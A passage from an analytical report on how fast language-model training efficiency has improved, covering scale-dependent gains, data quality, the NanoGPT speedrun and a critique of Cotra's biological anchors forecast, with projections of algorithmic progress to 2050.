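One other change, in how developers divide a compute budget between parameters and data, did depend on scale. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any increase in compute to add parameters. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that parameters and data should grow about equally. For a budget of 10²³ FLOP, the Kaplan rule gives a model with about 220 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens of data. The Chinchilla rule gives about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching to the Chinchilla rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 7 at 10²³. This assumes that developers followed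 the Kaplan rule before 2022, which is unclear for many models.

The next table extends these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as the compute budget for 2023.

| Change | Compute saved | OOM |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 2.55 |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 0.57 |
| Smaller changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6× | 0.41 |
| Not explained | 6.5× | 0.81 |
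| Total | 22,000× | 4.34 |

The explained changes multiply to a gain of about 3,360×, or 2.1× per year from 2012 to 2023. Measured in orders of magnitude, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the explained gain and about 72% of the full 22,000× gain.

These figures depend on extrapolating from LSTM runs that used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the scale in the table. If the true gap between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the explained saving could range from 485× to 35,860×, even with the curves fixed to the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Better tuning might also improve LSTMs, which few researchers have tried to scale up. The finding that two changes dominate is more robust, because it held in all of these sensitivity tests.

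Mixture of experts may also belong with the scale-dependent changes. Gundlach and colleagues count it as a constant 2× saving. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay from the research organisation Forethought, cites two papers that found savings of 7× at 10²² FLOP and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP, with the saving growing with compute in both. The two estimates differ widely, but if either is right, even less of the past gain was independent of scale.

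### How the baseline changes the rate

When the gains from some improvements depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that all use the same methods, each trained with more compute than the last. Compared with LSTMs, the series becomes about 63% more efficient each year, because larger runs widen the Transformer's advantage. Compared with ordinary Transformers, every model in the series is 2× more efficient, so the growth rate is 0%. Over ten years, the LSTM comparison would show efficiency rising about 130× without any new methods.

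The scaling curves of current Transformers already include their steeper slope relative to LSTMs. A forecaster who uses one of these curves to predict the benefit of more compute, and then adds a yearly efficiency gain measured against LSTMs, counts the gain from that slope twice.

It isn't clear how much of the 8-month halving time comes from this effect. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the data behind that estimate includes many post-2018 models of various dates and sizes. If later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, a fit to that data should in principle show no progress, although the link between date and size makes the result noisy.

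Estimated efficiency gains are slower when compute is held fixed. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have improved by only about 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would give for hardware in ten years. Using an earlier version of their results, Forethought estimated that efficiency doubled about every 13 months with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, compared with about every 7 months when compute grew as it actually did. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch to Transformers.

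### Data against model design

The 22,000× figure is based on pretraining loss on standard text datasets, which reflects little of the benefit of better training data. Data matters more when researchers measure benchmark scores. Alex Fogelson, one of Gundlach's coauthors, has said that they don't claim data must explain the remaining gap.

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the gains came from better data. Developers have moved from raw web text to heavily processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. They also spend a lot on data. Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025. This spending shows that developers value data, but not how much compute the data saves. Millidge also thinks that other algorithmic advances, such as new optimizers and better reinforcement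 learning (training by trial and error), had begun to contribute more by 2025.

In a September 2026 experiment, researchers measured the two contributions separately. They chose a public model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, starting with GPT-2 and OpenWebText and ending with OLMo 2 and UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText contains pages that Reddit users had linked to, while UltraFineWeb is much larger and was filtered with more sophisticated methods. They trained models with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP on different combinations of recipe and dataset, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

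At 10¹⁹ FLOP, moving from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one saved 12.0× in compute (1.51× per year), and moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one saved 3.7× (1.24× per year). Changing both together saved about 15× over the six years (1.57× per year). Multiplying the separate savings would give 44×, about three times as much, so here too the separate figures overstate the combined gain.

The choice of benchmarks probably affected the result. Models trained on The Pile, a dataset that includes computer code, patents and scientific papers, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText, perhaps only because patents and code don't help a model answer easy questions in English. Very different data could work best for tests of programming or advanced mathematics.

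The small scale may have made the model recipes look less useful than they are. Some of their changes stop large training runs from failing or make long texts practical to process, and neither benefit shows up at 10¹⁹ FLOP. Every model also had the same tokenizer and the same limit on text length, so the results exclude any gains from either.

Experiments on small models may also overestimate how much good data helps large models, which have more capacity to learn from poor text. Forethought cites a paper that found filtering data becomes less useful as compute grows, until the best choice is not to filter at all.

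Still, the choice of dataset can matter in much larger runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports Nvidia's results for models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, which takes about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. The average score on ten benchmarks was 60.1 with the best of three datasets and 53.2 with the worst. That difference was larger than the gain from the change in model design that the paper examines. The worst dataset was FineWeb-Edu, which is itself carefully curated. The best included text that Nvidia had rewritten, and the paper suggests this helped because models learn a fact better when it is worded in several ways. At this scale, rewriting text may be more valuable than discarding it.

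### Byrnes's account and an objection from open models

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes also concludes that learning algorithms explain less of the progress than people assume. He credits the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction with large efficiency gains, but guesses that everything else in the core learning algorithm probably improved efficiency by less than 10× between 2018 and early 2026, or about 30% per year. His guess includes 2–3× from mixture of experts, less than 1.5× from the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and about 2× from newer methods.

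He treats four other kinds of progress separately:

- Some methods let models process much longer texts. He thinks these are very important but doesn't know how to quantify them.
- Engineers adapt programs to particular chips and training setups. This might give a 20× saving over a careless first version, but it has a ceiling, because a program can't use more than 100% of a chip's capacity.
- Developers use better data, including text by paid experts and text that other models generate.
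- Training with human feedback, long reasoning and the use of tools all change what a model can do, in ways that he doesn't think efficiency captures.

Byrnes is therefore sceptical of a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, that efficiency was improving about 4× per year. Byrnes takes this to imply a gain of at least 3,000× over seven years, and suspects that some of it is hardware progress counted twice. A commenter replied that Amodei was describing the current rate, which could be higher than the earlier one. Byrnes acknowledges that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows far more about it.

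Another commenter argued that public data on open models contradicted the first version of the post. Part of the objection was about the share of chip capacity that large training runs use. One system used 30% in 2019, and three others used between 38% and 55% in 2024 and 2025, a difference of less than 2×. This is good evidence that engineering for particular chips hasn't produced a large, growing gain. Byrnes accepted the point and now says much of that work only keeps utilization from falling as clusters of chips grow.

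The commenter also listed many methods in DeepSeek and Kimi models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, and said that one of them, the Muon optimizer, gave a gain of about 2× on its own. One of the paper's authors answered that the study covers only 2012 to mid-2023, which excludes innovations such as Muon. The list is still a reason to doubt that recent gains are as small as Byrnes thinks. But the number of methods doesn't show how much compute they save together, especially since gains in the ablations didn't simply multiply.

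The last part of the objection compared three families of models on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched the scores of Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, both from 2023, with about a tenth of the compute. The commenter saw no obvious algorithm in the Gopher paper to explain this, and took it as evidence of gains missing from the list of known methods. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books, and far more news. He granted that DeepMind may also have been better at training models. The comparison can't separate the two explanations, but it does show that newer models don't always have better methods and data.

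### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that holds data fixed and documents every improvement. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a loss of 3.28 as fast as they can. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds), a speedup of 31×. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes a further record of 81.2 seconds in May.

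A 31× speedup in 22 months is about 6.5× per year, but most of it came from ideas that already existed. METR used an AI model to help classify the source of each idea. Techniques that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, techniques they adapted contributed 3.0, and ideas that originated in the contest contributed only 1.6. The first 20 records included one idea that originated in the contest, the Muon optimizer, which developers later used in the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

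Measuring from the original GPT-2 in 2019 gives a much slower rate. METR cites separate analyses by Parker Whitfill and Hans Gundlach that both put FLOP efficiency gains at about 1.6–1.7× per year. Their totals differ more, partly because they count different things. Whitfill estimates that training became 707 times faster on fixed hardware, which includes gains from better use of the chips. Gundlach estimates that the cost fell by a factor of about 75.

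Gundlach finds that contestants achieved nearly all of the speedup since 2024 by using fewer operations. Other improvements added only about 1.1×, but the starting code was already well optimised for the chips. Between 2019 and 2024, the cost of training the full-sized GPT-2 fell from at least $43,000 to $672. He attributes about 10× of this drop to cheaper hardware and 3× to fewer operations, which leaves a little over 2× for better use of the chips. The inputs are so uncertain that the true gain from better use of the chips could be negligible.

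The NanoGPT speedrun record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 and then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. A rate of progress measured over a short period can therefore be misleading, even when every run is public.

We also can't tell from the contest how the gains would change at the frontier. Speedups on a second track, which uses a 350-million-parameter model, are similar to those for the smaller model but slightly lower, so there is no sign that they grow with scale. Some of the tricks probably work only at one size. Gundlach also roughly accounts for better data and better use of it, which raises the rate since 2019 to about 2.2× per year.

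### If compute growth slows or good data runs short

Slower growth in the size of training runs would have little direct effect on improvements that save the same proportion of compute at any scale. Small-scale estimates of the gains from model design range from 1.24× per year in the September 2026 experiment to about 1.6× per year in the speedrun, or 0.09 to 0.2 OOM per year.

The savings from existing scale-dependent changes would stop growing, but developers would keep them. A company that kept its training runs at today's size would still have the Transformer's full advantage at that size. Progress would slow sharply when measured against LSTMs but not against today's Transformers, because progress from that later baseline doesn't include the switch from LSTMs. The Chinchilla correction has mostly been used up, since developers who already balance parameters and data well can't gain much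 by correcting the balance.

New scale-dependent ideas would be harder to find because they can look modest or even harmful in small experiments, and researchers might overlook them without larger runs. This is also an argument against AI research speeding itself up quickly on a fixed stock of compute. But Forethought notes that the past rate of discovery may be a poor guide, because each new level of compute may open up improvements that didn't exist at smaller scales. Researchers with a large but fixed stock of compute could therefore have more left to discover than that rate suggests.

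Post-training adds to the uncertainty. Reinforcement learning rewards success, so a model that almost never succeeds learns little from it, and the method seems to work poorly below a certain scale. Nobody has published a clean estimate of how its efficiency gains change with compute.

A shortage of good data would threaten the 1.51× yearly gain that came from better datasets. Most of the datasets in that experiment were different selections from the same crawl of the web, and developers can't keep improving a fixed stock of text by selection alone. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large training run has to repeat it many times, which works less well than using more text of lower average quality. Rewritten text, expert work and synthetic data could extend the supply, but the experiment didn't test how far. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*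 (2026) argues that shortages would slow AI-driven progress without stopping it from accelerating. One problem it describes is that each new kind of AI method starts with no body of examples to learn from.

Which shortage matters more depends on how the forecaster measures progress. Much of the progress measured by pretraining loss came from a few changes that became more valuable as compute grew, so a slowdown in compute would affect those rates more. More of the progress measured by benchmarks came from data. Ho observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependence does. If compute growth and data improvements both stopped, a forecaster relying on the small-scale evidence would forecast 0.09 to 0.2 OOM per year, less than half the 0.45 implied by an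 8-month halving time.

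## How the biological anchors report handled algorithmic progress

The small-scale evidence supports rates of 0.09 to 0.2 OOM per year, which are close to those in the best-known long-range AI forecast. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) assumed that algorithms would gain between 0.09 and 0.15 OOM per year. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the report while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to estimate when a developer could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), which is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Her median date was about 2050. By 2026 many forecasters thought that was too late, and the main retrospective review attributed the late date to her figures for algorithmic progress.

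### Compute needed and compute affordable

Cotra's model compares two quantities. R is the training compute that a transformative model would need if developers had only the methods of 2020. C is the training compute that a developer could afford in a given year. Algorithmic progress reduces the requirement, so a transformative model becomes affordable in the first year when

C ≥ R / A

where A is the algorithmic efficiency gain since 2020. Multiplying both sides by A gives A × C ≥ R, so the model asks when effective compute, with 2020 as the base year, will reach R.

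C depends on the price of compute and how much developers spend. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a 2022 guide to the report, lists the main assumptions, which are that the price of compute halves about every 2.5 years and levels off after falling by 6 OOM, and that spending on a single training run grows until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest country. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2021 interview by Daniel Filan, Cotra said that spending starts at $1 billion and reaches the 1% level, close to $1 trillion, around 2050.

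R is much harder to estimate. Cotra took the human brain as her reference point, at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and considered six ways to get from there to the compute needed for training. These are the biological anchors:

- Lifetime: training takes about as much compute as a human brain performs by age 32, adjusted upwards because artificial systems learn less efficiently.
- Short-horizon network: a neural network with about ten times the brain's computing power learns from examples that each last up to 17 minutes.
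- Medium-horizon network: the same network learns from examples that last between 17 minutes and 12 days.
- Long-horizon network: the same network learns from examples that last between 12 days and 32 years.
- Genome: the model has only about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes (750 million), but each example lasts a year or more.
- Evolution: training takes as much compute as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons.

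The horizon is how long a model has to act before it gets useful feedback. A model that predicts the next word finds out immediately whether it was right, while a model that learns to run research projects might have to wait a year. Cotra multiplied three quantities together:

training compute = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

Making each example a thousand times longer therefore makes training take a thousand times as much compute. She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Her overall estimate of R covered about 22 orders of magnitude.

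According to Epoch AI, combining the anchors with the forecast of affordable compute gave a probability of about 8% that a transformative model would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

### The rates and ceilings

Cotra made a separate forecast of algorithmic progress for each anchor. The weights in this table come from Part 3 of the report and the other figures from Part 4, where Cotra turned the anchors into dates.

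| Anchor | Weight | Median FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Halving time | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 2 OOM |
| Short-horizon network | 20% | 10³¹ | 3 years | 2 OOM |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 3 OOM |
| Medium-horizon network | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 3 OOM |
| Long-horizon network | 15% | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 4 OOM |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 5 OOM |

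The other 10% of the weight is on the possibility that training would need more compute than any of the anchors suggest.

The anchors that require more training compute generally assume faster algorithmic progress and higher ceilings on it. Cotra reasoned that if transformative AI already takes fairly little compute to train, today's methods must be close to the best possible, so there is less left to gain. She told Filan that she had basically made up the ceilings, "with very little to go on".

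Uncapped halving from 2020 would exceed most of these ceilings by 2050. A halving time of 2 years means 15 halvings in 30 years, or 4.5 OOM. The medium-horizon anchor would reach its ceiling of 3 OOM in 2040.

Cotra didn't use plain halving, though. She used a logistic curve for the logarithm of the gain, so progress is nearly steady at first and slows as it approaches the ceiling. She said that her curves level off only after about 2060. The halving time and the ceiling don't fully determine such a curve, but a simple version shows how much it matters:

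gain in OOM = M × (2 / (1 + e^(−2st/M)) − 1)

M is the ceiling, s is the starting rate in OOM per year and t is the number of years since 2020. This is the upper half of a logistic curve, so the slowdown begins immediately but is slight in the early years. The last column of the next table uses this curve as an illustration, and Cotra's own curves may differ somewhat.

| Anchor | Plain halving to 2050 | Halving that stops at the ceiling | Gradual levelling |
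|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2.6 OOM | 2.0 OOM | 1.7 OOM |
| Short-horizon network | 3.0 OOM | 2.0 OOM | 1.8 OOM |
| Genome | 3.0 OOM | 3.0 OOM | 2.3 OOM |
| Medium-horizon network | 4.5 OOM | 3.0 OOM | 2.7 OOM |
| Long-horizon network | 4.5 OOM | 4.0 OOM | 3.2 OOM |
| Evolution | 4.5 OOM | 4.5 OOM | 3.6 OOM |

If halving continues up to the ceiling, every anchor except evolution reaches it by 2050, though the genome anchor only just does. Using Cotra's weights for the six anchors, the average gain by 2050 is 3.1 OOM if progress stops suddenly at the ceiling and 2.6 OOM if it levels off gradually. So she expected better algorithms to reduce the FLOP needed to train a transformative model by a factor of roughly 400 to 1,100 over 30 years.

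The forecast also depends on how good methods already were in 2020. Cotra acknowledged to Filan that someone could have made the same basic estimate of the brain's computing power at any time since about 1950. A forecaster in 1960 might have made the same estimate of R, even though methods were much worse then.

Cotra dealt with this in two ways. She compared human technologies with their natural counterparts, such as cameras with eyes, to judge how far behind nature current designs tend to be. This helped her decide that a transformative model would need about ten times the brain's computing power. She also made the estimate uncertain enough that shifting it by ten years' worth of algorithmic progress would make little difference. At a halving time of 2 years, ten years of progress is 1.5 OOM, which is small compared with the range of R. At 3× per year, it would be 4.8 OOM, a shift that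 would matter much more.

### Why Cotra chose slower rates than the data showed

Cotra's main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, with its 16-month halving time. Her other source was Grace's survey of six areas of computing, which she didn't examine closely because Grace wrote most of it before the deep learning boom and its results were hard to convert into compute at fixed performance. Instead she relied on Paul Christiano, one of her technical advisers, who thought the survey's results were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra then lengthened these figures to get her range of 2 to 3.5 years.

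Cotra thought progress towards a transformative model would be slower because researchers couldn't aim at it directly. An image classifier has a clear benchmark, and many people can work on reaching the same score with less compute. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so nobody could measure how much compute it took and try to reduce it. Any reductions would have to carry over from work on other systems, such as image classifiers and language models.

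She also thought a transformative model might depend on several partly separate abilities, such as vision, language and motor control. If each of these three took a third of the training compute, halving the compute needed for language alone would reduce the total by only a sixth.

Both arguments were reasonable in 2020, but later evidence hasn't supported the expectation that broad abilities would improve more slowly. Epoch AI's combined benchmark score implies a gain of about 6× per year, compared with 1.7× for Hernandez and Brown's image classifiers. Part of that difference comes from better data and post-training, which the image figure excludes, but developers trying to build more capable models benefit from those gains too.

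Cotra acknowledged that this part of the forecast was weak. She wrote that, of the model's four main components, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress", and that there was "massive room for judgment" in how much to adjust the rates. She told Filan that we know less about algorithmic progress than about hardware prices or spending, and that it varies the most between types of algorithm. When she shared the work in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that she had focused mostly on the model's structure and that the numbers were "very much in flux".

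### How breakthroughs enter the numbers

Cotra distinguished incremental progress from "breakthrough" progress. Incremental progress is the steady improvement of designs and learning algorithms, which the halving times describe. She used "breakthrough" to mean a change that makes training a transformative model broadly feasible when it had been impossible or astronomically expensive.

Cotra did not give breakthroughs a separate rate. They enter the model only through the 10% weight on R being larger than all the anchors. Part 3 of the report assumes, somewhat conservatively, that if R is that large, transformative AI won't arrive this century. However, the spreadsheet that Cotra described to Filan allows for some progress by lowering the 10% weight to 3% by 2100 and dividing the difference among the six anchors in proportion to their existing weights.

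Cotra didn't state a rate, but the fall from 10% to 3% implies one. If no anchor is sufficient in 2020, there is a 70% chance that one becomes sufficient by 2100, or about 1.5% per year if the annual chance is constant. But that chance applies only within the original 10%. If the weight falls linearly, only 2.6 percentage points move to the anchors by 2050, and some of those go to anchors that would still be unaffordable then.

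During the interview, Cotra changed the spreadsheet to see how much this mattered. Fixing the weight at 10% lowered the probability of transformative AI by 2100 from about 80% to about 70%, with most of the difference coming late in the century. She then restored the falling weight and removed incremental algorithmic progress instead. The probability by 2100 fell to 60%, and the probability by 2036 fell from about 20% to 12%. Breakthroughs therefore had much less influence on the forecast than incremental progress, especially before 2050.

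A breakthrough could also make an anchor that requires little compute more likely to work. Cotra's example was the lifetime anchor, which might have a 5% chance of working in 2020 but a 50% chance by 2080, once researchers had discovered how to make machines learn as efficiently as children. In the model, this would shift weight from the anchors that require more compute to the one that requires the least. She left this effect out, partly because she would have had to make up how the probabilities changed over time and partly because she didn't think it was important.

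This choice reflects the model's basic assumption that some amount of compute within the range of the anchors would be enough without any major new idea. Cotra thought that if that much compute suddenly became available, researchers could work out how to train a transformative model within a few years. She accepted that breakthroughs might bring the date forward, but did not think they were necessary. Someone who gives her assumption only a 10% chance will get at most about a 10% probability of transformative AI this century from the model, however fast ordinary algorithms improve.

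In Part 3, Cotra gave several reasons for putting only 10% on requirements above the evolution anchor:

- Machines already do some things that evolution strongly favoured, such as recognising objects, with vastly less compute than evolution used. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, a system that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, with about 10²³ FLOP. By her estimate, that is less than one second's worth of all the brain activity in our evolutionary history.
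- Evolution was wasteful. Populations were far larger than an efficient search would need, and whether an animal survived often depended on luck.
- The evolution anchor allows for a training run almost twenty orders of magnitude larger than anyone could reasonably afford in 2020. Cotra doubted that even experts could be confident that such a run would fail.

She thought 25% would also be defensible, but couldn't see how anyone would justify 50% or more. The evidence about object recognition shows that researchers can beat evolution by a huge margin on some abilities, but it doesn't show that they can do so on every ability a transformative model needs.

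### How the forecast compared with later data

In 2026 Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He thought most of Cotra's basic assumptions had held up well. In his view, progress since 2020 had mostly come from more compute, and effective compute had been a good way to measure it. To find out what had gone wrong, he used John Crox's 2025 comparison of earlier assumptions with Epoch AI's data. Crox was assessing a 2023 model by Tom Davidson that built on Cotra's, but Alexander applied most of the results to both models.

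| Growth per year | Assumed | Based on later data |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

(The 2.8× figure is the assumed growth in effective compute divided by the assumed gain in efficiency.)

The biological anchors report forecast that algorithmic efficiency would improve by 30% per year, but the later figure was 200%. Effective compute grew 0.47 orders of magnitude (OOM) per year faster than expected, or 4.7 OOM over a decade. Algorithms account for 0.36 OOM of the yearly gap, about three-quarters. According to Alexander, the forecasts for spending and hardware prices were fairly close. Cotra and Davidson left out the growing length of training runs, which explains part of the remaining gap.

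The share due to algorithms depends on the compute figures used. Epoch AI's November 2026 figure has training compute for frontier language models growing about 5× per year. Using that instead of 3.6× reduces the share to about 60%. Algorithms would still be the largest source of error, but faster growth in compute would matter much more than under Crox's figures.

Alexander argues that the original efficiency estimate was too low because AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target, while frontier developers work on hard problems with more room for improvement. This may be part of the explanation, but when Hernandez and Brown tried a harder image target, the halving time was 17 months, almost the same as before. So the difference between image classifiers and language models may matter more than the difficulty of the target.

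Cotra's choice of data was a bigger mistake than lengthening the halving times. Using the 16-month figure unadjusted would have raised her assumed gain from 1.3× to 1.7× per year, which would have closed just under a third of the gap to 3× on a log scale. The rest of the gap came from treating image classifiers as a guide to all of AI, although the same study had found a six-month halving time for translation.

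The 3× figure is also uncertain. It is close to the gain implied by the 8-month halving time that Ho and colleagues found for language models, but their 90% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 22 months. Cotra's fastest halving time, 24 months, is just outside it. More recently, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimated a gain of about 3.5× per year. It uses a different measure of performance, the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete, and compares models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The agreement makes a rate around 3× more plausible, but comparisons within a few model families are sensitive to which families the researchers choose.

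### Whether one wrong input explains the late date

Alexander concludes that correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. As evidence, he cites Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model with Epoch AI's figures, which moved the date for human-level AI to 2030. The recalculation doesn't isolate the effect of algorithmic progress, because Crox also changed the growth of compute, and because Davidson's model, unlike Cotra's, lets AI speed up its own development.

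A simpler test is to follow one anchor through Cotra's model, such as the medium-horizon network, which has the most weight, and change one assumption at a time. AlphaStar's training run used 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million, so a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP around 2020. If the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, and a $1 billion training run uses 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If spending also doubles every 2.5 years, affordable compute grows by 0.24 orders of magnitude per year until 2050.

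The anchor's median requirement is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 methods, about 7.9 OOM more than a developer can afford in 2025. These are the years when different assumptions about algorithms close the gap:

| Algorithmic progress since 2020 | With the 3 OOM ceiling | Without a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 2 years (Cotra's rate) | 2045 | 2043 |
| Halving every 16 months | 2045 | 2039 |
| 3× per year | 2045 | 2033 |

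Changing only the rate doesn't affect the date here, because algorithmic progress reaches the ceiling before 2045 at all three rates. After that, the date depends only on how much compute is affordable. If progress slowed gradually instead of stopping suddenly at the ceiling, Cotra's rate would give a date of about 2047, and the faster rate would bring it forward by roughly two years. Removing only the ceiling also brings the date forward by just two years, while changing both the rate and the ceiling brings it forward by 12.

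Cotra told Filan that her results were more sensitive to the rate of progress than to the ceiling. That was true for small changes to her original figures, because at a halving time of two years or more the ceilings hardly mattered until the 2040s. At 3× per year, algorithms would have gained two orders of magnitude by 2024, three by 2026 and five by 2030. If that measured rate applies to transformative AI, her lower ceilings were far too low and developers have already passed them. If much of the measured gain instead doesn't reduce the compute needed for transformative AI, replacing her rate with 3× is the wrong correction.

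So Alexander is right that algorithmic progress can explain a large part of the late date, but the explanation needs both a faster rate and higher ceilings. These dates also apply only to the middle estimate of a single anchor. Cotra's overall median was later than 2045 because she gave some weight to the long-horizon and evolution anchors, whose training runs remain unaffordable for much longer.

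An error in R could have had the same effect. At Cotra's rates of growth, and without a ceiling, lowering R by about 4 OOM would also bring the medium-horizon date forward from 2043 to 2033. She thought errors of that size were quite possible, and for the lifetime and evolution anchors she used a standard deviation of about 5 OOM around the biological figure. Nobody will know the true value of R until someone trains a transformative model, so later data can show that effective compute grew faster than she assumed, but not that her estimate of R was right.

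The weights on the anchors seem to matter less than the rates. Cotra found that giving every anchor equal weight hardly changed the median but noticeably changed the probabilities for the next five to ten years. Alexander says keeping only the anchor based on the human brain with a horizon of hours to days also leaves the result almost the same, because the lower and higher anchors roughly cancel out. But changing the weights doesn't test whether all the anchors are too high or too low.

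Spending also affects the forecast, particularly in the early years. In Cotra's spreadsheet, raising initial spending from $1 billion to $100 billion increased the probability of transformative AI within five years from 3% to 10%. Doubling spending every year increased the probability by 2036 from 20% to 25%. Both changes are too small to move the median from 2050 to 2030.

Critics had noticed the weakness of the algorithmic forecast before the new data arrived. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the whole model essentially rested on the assumption that Moore's Law would continue. If computers keep getting cheaper for long enough, even a very expensive method such as repeating evolution eventually becomes affordable. Nostalgebraist added in passing that Cotra had based her algorithmic forecast on one paper about image classifiers, and complained that she had spent her time on the wrong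 parts of the model.

Alexander replies that continued hardware progress is only one of many background assumptions, and that calculating a date from it is still useful. But he accepts nostalgebraist's broader point that a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses. Cotra's own experiment partly supports the claim about Moore's Law. With no algorithmic progress, the model still gave a 60% probability of transformative AI by 2100, so cheaper computers and higher spending accounted for most of the long-run result. The model depended heavily on hardware mainly because she assumed slow algorithmic progress.

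Cotra moved her own median to about 2040 in August 2022. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the change to faster algorithmic gains than she had expected and to progress in scaling up models. The same review describes the Direct Approach, a later model from Epoch AI that also combines spending, hardware prices and algorithmic efficiency, but derives an upper limit on the required compute from scaling laws instead of using biological anchors. As of March 2026, its median was around 2033. A similar framework can give a much earlier date, but the Direct Approach changes both the compute requirement and the trends, so the comparison doesn't show which change matters most.

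In a 2022 critique, Marius Hobbhahn, now at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed, although he had two more years of data than she did. He also objected that she used single fixed values for the halving times of compute prices and algorithmic efficiency. He thought this made the model overconfident, and that she should have used probability distributions that change over time.

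Cotra used a Monte Carlo simulation for R, in which a computer drew thousands of random values from her estimates and combined them. For algorithms, hardware prices and spending, she entered one number for each year. The spread in her final dates therefore reflects uncertainty about R but not about the speed of algorithmic progress. Yet a halving time of 8 months gives a gain of 4.5 OOM in ten years, while a halving time of 36 months gives only 1 OOM. Including that range would have widened the forecast in both directions and would probably have raised the 8% probability of transformative AI before 2030.

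## Projecting to 2050 with a fixed rate and a ceiling

The simplest way to forecast algorithmic progress is to choose one rate, hold it for the whole period and stop if the gain reaches a ceiling:

gain in OOM = the smaller of s × t and M

Here s is the gain per year in OOM, t is the number of years since 2026 and M is the ceiling, also counted from 2026. For a forecast to 2050, t is 24. Without a ceiling, the formula gives these results:

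| Rate held from 2026 to 2050 | OOM per year | Gain by 2050 | As a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 36 months | 0.10 | 2.4 OOM | 256× |
| Halving every 24 months | 0.15 | 3.6 OOM | about 4,100× |
| Halving every 16 months | 0.23 | 5.4 OOM | about 260,000× |
| Halving every 8 months | 0.45 | 10.8 OOM | about 70 billion× |
| 3× per year | 0.48 | 11.5 OOM | about 280 billion× |
| 10× per year | 1.0 | 24 OOM | 10²⁴× |

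Over 24 years, an error of 0.1 OOM per year in the rate changes the result by 2.4 OOM, or a factor of about 250. The 2-to-22-month interval around the 8-month halving time would give from 4 to 43 OOM by 2050.

### Why the largest figures can't be literal

A gain of 24 OOM would reduce GPT-4's training run to 21 FLOP, which isn't enough to train a model with four parameters on a single token. The catch-up rates of 16× to 60× per year in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* would give a gain of 29 to 43 OOM by 2050, reducing the run to less than one operation.

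The 8-month halving time would also reduce GPT-4's training run to about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, enough to train a model with 10 million parameters on 5 million tokens. A model can't recall facts from text it never processed, however good the algorithm, and 5 million tokens is only a few dozen books. Some of what GPT-4 can do might eventually be possible with that little compute, but a model trained on so little text can't have GPT-4's broad knowledge.

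A gain of 11 OOM makes more sense for a capability that is far out of reach today. If a task would take 10⁴⁰ FLOP with 2026 methods, that gain would reduce the requirement to 10²⁹ FLOP. The ceiling therefore depends on the capability, as it does in Cotra's model.

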